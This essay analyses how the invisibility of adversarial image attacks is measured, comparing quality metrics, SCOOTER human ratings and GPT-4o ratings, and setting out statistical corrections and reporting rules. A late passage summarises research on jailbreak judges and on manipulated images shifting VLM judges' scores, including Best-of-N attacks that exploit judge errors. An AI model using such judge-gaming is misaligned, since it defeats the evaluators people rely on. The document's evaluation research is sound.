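Image-quality metrics are formulas or networks that score an image without written instructions. Authors who don't recruit human raters usually report these metrics rather than VLM ratings. Fazlija and colleagues found that several papers on unrestricted attacks, including those that introduced DiffAttack and ACA, rely on metrics alone. They also compared such scores with their own human ratings.

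### What the metrics calculate

SSIM, short for structural similarity, is a full-reference metric, so it compares an altered image with its original. It works on small patches. For a patch x of the original and the matching patch y of the altered image, the usual formula is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² the variance of its brightness and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by values near zero. The image's score is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1.

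The same noise lowers SSIM more in a smooth area than in a textured one. Suppose an attack adds random noise with a standard deviation of 8. In a patch of grass whose brightness has a standard deviation of 40, the part of the formula that contains the variances falls to about 0.98. In a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 5, it falls to 0.63. This fits human vision, because texture hides noise. But many implementations compute SSIM from brightness alone, so they miss much of any colour change.

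LPIPS compares two images by passing them through an object-recognition network and adding up the differences between the network's internal features for each. It weights those features to match people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to the original. Lower scores mean greater similarity.

TOPIQ also compares network features, but it was trained to predict the quality scores that people gave to distorted pictures. It uses features that represent the picture's content to weight each local distortion. A higher TOPIQ score means better quality.

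The Fréchet distance compares two whole sets of images instead of pairs. A network converts every image into a list of features, and each set is then summarised by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

The distance is zero if both sets have the same average features and vary in the same way. Researchers use it mainly for image generators, whose pictures have no originals.

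### Attack papers still use metrics in place of people

In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use SSIM, LPIPS and four other full-reference metrics "to assess human imperceptibility". Their attack, GDA, scores 0.916 on SSIM and 0.037 on LPIPS. They conclude that it keeps a comparable quality "from a human perspective", but the comparison involves no human raters.

The metrics don't clearly favour GDA either. Among the eight attacks that Zhang and colleagues compare, it leads on only three of the six metrics, although they say it does best on most of them. One of its three leads is 0.0001, and on HaarPSI, one of the other metrics, it ranks second to last.

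GDA also spreads its changes unevenly, which an average over the whole image can hide. Its budget is 8/255 per pixel value on average. By default, it distributes a fifth of this evenly and concentrates the rest in the regions most relevant to a caption of the picture. If relevance is uniform within one quarter of the picture and zero elsewhere, values in that quarter can change by up to 27.2/255, compared with 1.6/255 in the rest. That quarter would probably contain the person or animal that people look at first.

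Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also relied on pixel norms and a full-reference metric to claim that changes of up to 16/255 are invisible. Neither paper shows at what score people stop noticing a change.

### The most visible attack comes first

Fazlija and colleagues calculated eight scores for each of their six main attacks, seven of them using features from the image network DINOv2. Three of the seven, the Fréchet, kernel and sliced Wasserstein distances, measure how far apart the sets of altered and real images are. The other four (precision, recall, density and coverage) measure how much the two sets overlap in DINOv2's feature space, where similar images are close together. The eighth is the average TOPIQ score.

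They combined the scores using Borda points. On each metric, the best of the six attacks receives five points, the next best four, and so on down to zero. An attack can therefore earn at most 40 points across the eight metrics.

| Attack | Place by human mean | Borda points | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | Mean TOPIQ | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1 | 17 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.359 | 241 |
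| SemAdv | 2 | 21 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.458 | 422 |
| ACA | 3 | 11 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.278 | 1,270 |
| DiffAttack | 4 | 21 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.391 | 1,341 |
| cAdv | 5 | 19 | 548 | 0.074 | 0.299 | 914 |
| NCF | 6 | 31 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.346 | 2,736 |

NCF wins by ten Borda points, although people gave its images the lowest average rating. The rank correlation between Borda points and mean human ratings is about −0.55. Fazlija and colleagues call the metric-based ranking almost the direct opposite of the human one. That slightly overstates the disagreement for the combined ranking, since SemAdv does well in both, but the Fréchet distance alone puts the six attacks in exactly the reverse of the human order.

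NCF received 20 of its 31 points for coming first on the Fréchet distance, precision, recall and coverage. Recall and coverage measure how well a set of altered images reproduces the variety of the real photographs, which has little to do with whether any one image looks altered. Adding up the points gives these two scores as much weight as TOPIQ and the Fréchet distance.

### How a set-level distance can favour an obvious attack

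DINOv2's features mainly represent what a picture contains, and its training encourages similar features for differently coloured versions of the same photograph. Turning a lizard on a branch bright red may therefore change the features little, even though a person sees the problem immediately.

Metrics that compare sets of images can also miss a mismatch within a single picture. NCF takes its colours from real scenes. If it swaps the colours of a green lizard and a red bus, the set as a whole still contains plausible amounts of both colours. Full-reference metrics avoid this problem because they compare each altered image with its original.

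The number of images may matter too. NCF fooled the victim model with 2,736 images and AdvPP with only 241. A Fréchet distance estimated from a small set tends to be too large, because random variation moves the set's average features further from their true value, which adds to the distance. For two independent sets of 241 photographs from the same collection, the expected squared distance between their average features would be more than 11 times as large as for two sets of 2,736. The size of the effect in SCOOTER is unknown, because its sets aren't independent; every altered image comes from a real photograph.

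The published figures fit this explanation. NCF has the largest set and the lowest Fréchet distance, while AdvPP and SemAdv have the smallest sets and the highest distances. The usual estimate of the kernel distance doesn't grow systematically as sets shrink. By that measure, SemAdv and AdvPP are closest to the real photographs. The kernel distance has a rank correlation of 0.43 with the human means, compared with −1 for the Fréchet distance.

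Set size can't be the whole explanation, though, because NCF also scores better than ACA and DiffAttack on the kernel distance. Researchers could measure the effect of set size by repeatedly drawing 241 images from each attack and recalculating every distance. This would need no new human ratings.

### How well metrics predict the rating of a single image

In a second test, Fazlija and colleagues compared each altered image's average human rating with its scores on 15 full-reference metrics, including SSIM, LPIPS and TOPIQ. They reversed the sign of metrics where a low score means high quality, so a positive rank correlation always means agreement with people.

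TOPIQ did best overall, with the highest correlation of all 15 metrics on four of the six attacks, but its correlation was more than weak only on SemAdv, at 0.459. It was 0.267 on DiffAttack, 0.135 on ACA, 0.127 on NCF, 0.097 on AdvPP and −0.057 on cAdv. PieAPP did best on cAdv, at 0.169, and PSNR, which depends only on the average squared pixel difference, did best on NCF, at 0.149.

SSIM was the worst metric on SemAdv, with a correlation of 0.071. This may be because SemAdv changes hue and saturation but not brightness (as its colour system defines it), so an SSIM score based on brightness would reflect only part of the change.

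The low correlations aren't all equally strong evidence against the metrics, because some of the human averages rest on very few ratings. AdvPP's images have about ten ratings each, while the 1,839 NCF images that were rated at all have fewer than two on average. An average of two ratings depends heavily on who happened to see the image, which no metric can predict.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Let r be the correlation between two people's ratings of the same images and k the number of ratings per image. Even a perfect metric would then reach a correlation of only about

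√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

with the observed averages. Fazlija and colleagues have released the ratings needed to estimate r, but without an estimate the table has to assume a value, here 0.2 for every attack. The last column divides TOPIQ's correlation by the highest possible one to estimate what it would be without rater noise.

| Attack | Ratings per rated image | Highest possible correlation if r = 0.2 | TOPIQ, observed | TOPIQ, corrected |
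|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 8.8 | 0.83 | 0.459 | 0.55 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | 0.68 | −0.057 | −0.08 |
| NCF | 1.7 | 0.54 | 0.127 | 0.23 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.60 | 0.267 | 0.45 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.85 | 0.097 | 0.11 |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.135 | 0.22 |

For NCF, the correction nearly doubles the correlation, so the low figure is partly due to noise. People rated nearly all of NCF's images as modified, which leaves few real differences between images for raters to agree on. This means r may be below 0.2, in which case the true correction could be even larger.

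Rater noise explains very little of the weak correlation for AdvPP. Even if r were only 0.05, TOPIQ's corrected correlation would be about 0.16. The correction is only approximate for rank correlations, but its error would have to be very large to change this conclusion. With 241 images, the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation of 0.097 runs from about −0.03 to 0.22, so it is unclear whether TOPIQ, the best of the 15 metrics, predicts at all which AdvPP images people find convincing.

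The metrics and SCOOTER's participants disagree partly because a full-reference metric compares an image with its original, while participants judged each image without seeing the original. A good metric should therefore register even a believable colour change that participants would overlook. ACA, which redraws the whole picture, has the lowest average TOPIQ score of the six attacks, although participants ranked it third. TOPIQ might more closely match ratings from people who could also see the original.

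### A fair comparison with GPT-4o

GPT-4o's average ratings rank the six attacks much closer to the human order than the combined metrics do, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But the combined metrics are a weak baseline, because several of them don't measure whether a picture looks modified. Of the eight individual scores, the kernel distance has the highest correlation, at 0.43, and TOPIQ reaches 0.37. GPT-4o's correlation is higher than both, even though it saw only the altered image and so had less information than TOPIQ. With only six attacks, the difference could easily be chance.

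Fazlija and colleagues published correlations on single images for the metrics but not for GPT-4o. A comparison using their released data should use the same images for both and treat each attack separately, because the number of ratings per image varies widely between attacks. On AdvPP, GPT-4o would need a correlation of only about 0.1 to match TOPIQ. It rated that attack's images a full point too leniently on average, but it could still have put them in the right order.

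### Predictors trained on human ratings

A third option is to collect human ratings once and train a network to predict them for new images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* for attacks that cover a car with a pattern so that a vision system fails to recognise it. They had surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks and found that 20 claimed their attacks were natural or stealthy, but 11 of those offered no experiment to support the claim.

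The Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset contains 2,688 images from a driving simulator. The images show five attacks, an ordinary painted car and a clean car, each from the same range of angles and distances and in the same lighting. Each of 126 participants looked at 320 images for 2.5 seconds apiece while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated each image's naturalness from 1 to 5. Every image has ratings from at least ten people, about as many as each AdvPP image has in SCOOTER. Clean cars averaged 3.93, and MeshAdv, the attack rated most natural, averaged 2.77.

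Li and colleagues then trained a network called Dual Prior Alignment (DPA) on these ratings. DPA scores a picture without comparing it to the original. It estimates the probability of each of the five ratings, then averages the ratings weighted by those probabilities. If it gives a picture a 50% chance of a 2 and a 50% chance of a 3, the score is 2.5. During training, it learns to match the spread of people's ratings as well as their average, and to rely on the parts of the picture that people looked at rather than irrelevant details in the background.

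Li and colleagues tested DPA and other methods on PAN and on 504 photographs of real scenes, which participants had rated in the same way. The table shows each method's rank correlation with the human ratings. HyperIQA is an existing image-quality network, and ResNet-50 is an ordinary image network.

| Method | Simulated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
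| ResNet-50 trained on PAN | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| HyperIQA trained on PAN | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.43 |

On the simulated images, most of the improvement came from the human ratings rather than DPA's design. A ResNet-50 reached 0.11 without training on PAN and 0.69 with it. The extra training on gaze and on the spread of ratings added another 0.06.

DPA's correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.43 on the real photographs. It was still the highest, but its lead over SSIM shrank from 0.29 to 0.07, even though SSIM was probably at a disadvantage. SSIM needs an original for comparison, and outside a simulator it is hard to photograph a clean car from exactly the same position in the same light. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also distort the network features that metrics such as LPIPS rely on. If so, the attacks would partly fool the metric as well as the victim model.

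This test doesn't show how DPA would handle a new attack. The 504 real photographs cover 72 views (eight vertical angles, three horizontal angles and three backgrounds), or seven photographs per view. They therefore probably show the same five attacks and two harmless versions of the car as the simulated images, but in new scenes. Anyone evaluating a newly invented attack needs a predictor that also works on traces missing from its training data.

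Researchers could use SCOOTER's ratings to train a similar predictor for unrestricted attacks, as Fazlija and colleagues propose. The ratings cover 5,619 altered images, twice the size of PAN, but most of those images have only a few ratings each. Researchers could test the predictor by training it on five attacks and measuring its accuracy on the sixth, leaving out each attack in turn. A predictor that had learned only to recognise NCF's strong colours and DiffAttack's smooth surfaces should fail when AdvPP is left out.

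Attack designers could also use a predictor to improve their images. Li and colleagues have made early attempts at this with DPA, and Fazlija and colleagues hope a better metric will lead to more convincing adversarial examples. But an attack that changes an image until the predictor gives it a high score may exploit the predictor's mistakes instead of making the image look more natural. The score would then no longer be independent evidence of imperceptibility, so people would have to rate the new images.

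## How should a vision-language model's ratings be used when an attack is evaluated?

At June 2025 prices, GPT-4o could rate 2,966 altered images for about $4.90, whereas a human study of one attack cost about £215 ($293). The human study yielded 5,000 ratings, so each human rating cost about 35 times as much as one from GPT-4o. The model also has to rate the unaltered photographs, which adds another $4.90, but only once per model and prompt.

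A first check with a VLM therefore costs about $10 and pays for itself if it makes one in thirty human studies unnecessary. Whether it can do so depends on what researchers can conclude from the ratings.

### Low ratings and high ratings

A VLM rating far below that of unaltered photographs is a reason to doubt that an attack is invisible. The designer can then revise the attack before paying for human raters, and a reviewer can ask for a human study. A high rating doesn't prove that people would accept the images, as GPT-4o's positive average for AdvPP showed.

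The two possible errors also have different consequences. If a VLM wrongly rejects an attack, the designer loses some time, and a human study can still overturn the result. If it wrongly accepts one and nobody checks, a false claim of invisibility is published. It therefore makes sense to reject a claim of invisibility based on a VLM's ratings, but not to accept one based on them alone.

Even a low rating is only provisional evidence. Its strength depends on how often the VLM gives low ratings to visible attacks and how often it gives them to invisible ones:

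odds of visible after a low rating = odds before × P(low | visible) / P(low | invisible)

Suppose that 80% of new attacks are visible, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that the VLM gives all of these a low rating. If it also gives a low rating to 5% of invisible attacks, the odds that an attack with a low rating is visible are 80 to 1, so the attack is almost certainly visible. If it gives a low rating to half of the invisible attacks, the odds are only 8 to 1. If it gives a low rating to every attack, including those that people can't see, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and the rating provides no information about whether the attack is visible.

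Nobody knows which of these cases applies to GPT-4o, because people could see the changes made by all six attacks it rated. Testing it on a few invisible attacks would not be enough to find out. If GPT-4o gave none of six such attacks a low rating, its true error rate on invisible attacks could still be as high as 39% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Bringing that limit below 10% would take 29 invisible attacks without an error.

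### Correcting the model's average with a few human ratings

Researchers don't have to choose between a cheap biased answer and an expensive reliable one. They can have a VLM rate every image, ask people to rate a random subset, and use the subset to correct the VLM's average. If the attack has N images, of which people rate n, and f(xᵢ) and yᵢ are the model's and the human rating of image i, the estimate of the human average is

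(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The first sum covers all N images and the second only the n that people rated. According to *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), survey statisticians have used this method, the difference estimator, since the 1970s. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed it into a general framework for machine-learning predictions. The framework gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about how the model works.

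For AdvPP, GPT-4o's average rating was 0.498, and human ratings were on average 1.017 points lower. The corrected estimate, 0.498 − 1.017 = −0.519, equals the human average only because the correction uses the whole human study. With a subset, the correction would depend on which images were drawn, so the estimate would need a confidence interval.

The correction removes any constant leniency. If a VLM rated every image one point too high, a few human ratings would be enough to correct it. The uncertainty comes from errors that differ from image to image.

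According to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), the interval is valid only if the model is independent of the human data used for the correction and both sets of images are random samples. The first condition means researchers can't adjust the prompt to fit those human ratings.

The second condition rules out the shortcut of showing people only the images that the VLM accepted. Suppose that a VLM rates half of an attack's images +2 and the other half −2, while people rate all of them −1. The VLM's average is 0, so the right correction is −1. Among the accepted images, however, people's ratings are 3 points lower than the VLM's. Applying a correction of −3 to the whole set would give an estimate of −3, below the bottom of the scale.

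### How much human work this saves

*PPI++* (2023) points out that an unweighted correction can give a wider interval than the human ratings alone if the model's predictions are inaccurate. This could easily happen with AdvPP, because GPT-4o's ratings of its images had a large standard deviation of 1.52. Suppose the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.3 with GPT-4o's. The differences yᵢ − f(xᵢ) then have a variance of 2.65, compared with 1.44 for the human ratings, so researchers would need 84% more human ratings for the same precision. With these standard deviations, the unweighted correction would help only if the correlation were above 0.63.

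*PPI++* solves this by multiplying the model's ratings by a weight λ:

λ · (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − λf(xᵢ))

With λ = 0, the estimate is the human average, and with λ = 1, it is the unweighted correction. The best λ is ρσ_y/σ_f, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of ratings and σ_y and σ_f are their standard deviations. In the example, the best λ is 0.24, which lowers the variance from 1.44 to 1.31, whereas the unweighted correction raises it.

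With the best weight λ and a very large number of model ratings, the share of human ratings saved is ρ², so a correlation ρ of 0.3 saves 9% and one of 0.8 saves 64%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares automatic metrics by this saving, not by how well they replace people. A metric with a strong negative correlation can save as much as one with a strong positive correlation, because λ can be negative.

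The saving is smaller when the attack has few images for the model to rate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which 2,000 model ratings with ρ² = 0.70 reduce the number of human reviews to 65. This fits a target precision of 200 human reviews in the formula

1/200 = (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N

The table applies the same formula to AdvPP and NCF, whose sets are the smallest and largest in SCOOTER. It shows how many images people would have to rate, once each, to match the precision that 200 human-rated images give without a model.

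| Correlation | AdvPP (241 images) | NCF (2,736 images) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 197 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 190 | 153 |
| 0.8 | 154 | 76 |

The formula treats the images as a sample of everything the attack could produce. Even a correlation of 0.8 would save only 23% of the human ratings for AdvPP, because a model's ratings can't make up for the small number of images. The saving is therefore smallest for attacks that rarely fool the victim model, which in SCOOTER were also the attacks that people found hardest to see.

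The relevant correlation is between model and human ratings of single images from the same attack, not the 0.94 across the six attack averages. Fazlija and colleagues don't report this single-image correlation for GPT-4o. For comparison, TOPIQ would save at most 21% of the human ratings for SemAdv and 1% for AdvPP, if its ordinary correlations are close to its rank correlations.

Model ratings are so cheap that they can be worthwhile even if they save only a little on a human study. If the study's cost is proportional to its number of human ratings, $10 of model ratings saves more than it costs once ρ exceeds about 0.18.

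### Applying the correction to a rating gap

Imperceptibility depends on the gap between the average ratings of real and altered images, so both averages need correcting. Correction may help less for the real photographs, because GPT-4o rated nearly nine in ten of them "definitely real", which leaves little variation that could predict which ones people doubt.

Researchers can estimate the gap by drawing real and altered images independently, as Fazlija and colleagues did, or by collecting ratings of both versions of the same photographs. Gao and colleagues show that neither design is always more efficient, although the paired design generally did better on their machine-translation data. A paired study of imperceptibility should show the two versions to different people, since anyone who saw both could compare them.

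The standard formulas also assume that ratings are independent, which isn't true when each person rates a hundred images. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) leaves such clustered data to future work. It also finds that the sample-size formulas become noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20 human-labelled items. More model ratings can reduce the uncertainty from the choice of images but not from the choice of people, so a study with three raters would still depend heavily on those three.

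### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) addresses the stricter question of whether researchers can use a model's ratings without correction. Its test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the others. The annotator has to do better by more than a set margin, because human work costs more. The model passes if it wins this comparison, with statistical significance, against at least half of the annotators.

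This test doesn't suit SCOOTER's data, because it needs the same people to rate the same images, and each of SCOOTER's participants saw a different random selection. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their test works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with repetition, and three human ratings for each.
2. Calculate how well the three ratings agree, using Krippendorff's alpha.
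3. Replace one of the three ratings for each item with the model's rating and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if alpha falls by less than the allowed margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). If the human alpha is 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so the alpha with the model included has to stay above 0.34.

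Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1. About 100 items are often enough. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, and with a standard prompt the models passed in 71 of 201 cases. On CIFAR-10H, an image dataset whose correct labels are known, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

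AdvPP has about ten human ratings per image, so it meets the requirements as long as its raters agreed well enough. NCF averages about one rating per image, but random assignment should have given roughly 280 of its images three or more ratings, which is also enough. However, people rated almost all of NCF's images as modified. This raises chance agreement, so alpha may be low even though the raters hardly disagree.

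Adding real photographs would raise alpha, but it could also make the test too easy. A model that can tell NCF's red lizards from ordinary photographs might pass on a set that mixes attacks and still misjudge AdvPP. Researchers should therefore run the test on each attack separately, with the real photographs included.

GPT-4o would probably do worse on this test than under the weighted correction. Its leniency towards AdvPP lowers its agreement with the human ratings, which worsens its result in step 3. But the weighted correction removes any leniency that is the same for every image.

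Omar and colleagues note that no test based on human ratings can reveal errors that people and the model share. This limitation matters less for imperceptibility than for tasks where the ratings stand in for an objective truth, because a model that fails to detect an alteration people also miss has correctly predicted how they see the image.

### When the attack has been chosen for its score

All of these methods become less reliable if the attack's designer has already used the VLM's score. Suppose a designer makes 20 versions of an attack and keeps the one that the VLM rates highest. If the scores follow a bell curve, its score will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. If the VLM's scores for the versions have a correlation of 0.3 with the average human ratings, the expected improvement in human ratings is only 0.3 × 1.87 ≈ 0.56 standard deviations, so most of the apparent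 improvement is error in the VLM's scores.

If an attack optimises its images directly for the VLM's score, the search may find images that the VLM misjudges, and the score may then no longer correlate with human ratings at all. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, show that altering images can shift VLM judges' scores.

Research on text offers an analogy, though not direct evidence about images. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines language models that judge whether an attack has made a chatbot produce harmful text. Such judges had agreed well with people on standard test sets, but when the study compared four of them with 6,642 human labels across several attacks and victim models, their accuracy often fell close to chance. For one judge and victim model, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the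 attack, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

The study probably understates how accurate the judges would be on an attack's full output. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases. But an attack that keeps only outputs that pass a judge also removes most of the easy cases. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, generates up to 10,000 responses and picks the one that a judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate based on the judge's scores, but the lowest after correction for responses that people considered harmless.

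The judges were also sometimes wrong when they agreed almost unanimously. If VLMs share errors in the same way, ratings of an attack's images from several VLMs would not replace human ratings.

The difference estimator remains valid for an attack that was tuned on the VLM's score, as long as people rate a random subset of the final images. The tuning doesn't bias the estimate, but it may lower the correlation between the VLM's ratings and the human ones, in which case the VLM saves less human work. Human ratings collected before the tuning can't be used for the correction because they are ratings of different images.

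Repeated human studies also create a selection problem. If a designer keeps revising and retesting a visible attack until it passes, each attempt has up to a 5% chance of a false pass. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one is up to 23%.

### What a paper should report

For text judges, Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends reporting precision and recall on a subset with human labels. For imperceptibility, precision would be the share of images flagged by the VLM that people also reject, and recall the share of images rejected by people that the VLM also flags. A paper that uses VLM ratings should report these figures along with the following:

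- The exact model version and date, because a provider can change or withdraw a model. The settings, the size of the images sent and the number of repeated runs belong here too.
- The full prompt, including any example images, and whether the researchers adjusted it after seeing human ratings.
- The VLM's ratings of unaltered photographs from the same source, as the baseline for its rating gap.
- Results for each attack and not only for all of them together, with the number of images and the spread of the ratings.
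- How the researchers chose the human subset, how many people rated each image, and how well their ratings correlate with the VLM's within each attack.
- Whether the VLM's scores played any part in designing or selecting the attack, and how many versions the researchers tried.
- The decision rule, fixed before anyone sees the ratings.

The last item matters because the sign of GPT-4o's average and its rating gap lead to opposite conclusions about AdvPP, so a researcher who chose the rule afterwards could report either one.

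A suitable rule would be for researchers to revise the attack if the whole 95% confidence interval for the VLM's rating gap is above 0.2, and otherwise to collect human ratings. They would then call the attack imperceptible only if the gap in human ratings, with or without the weighted correction, passed the equivalence test.
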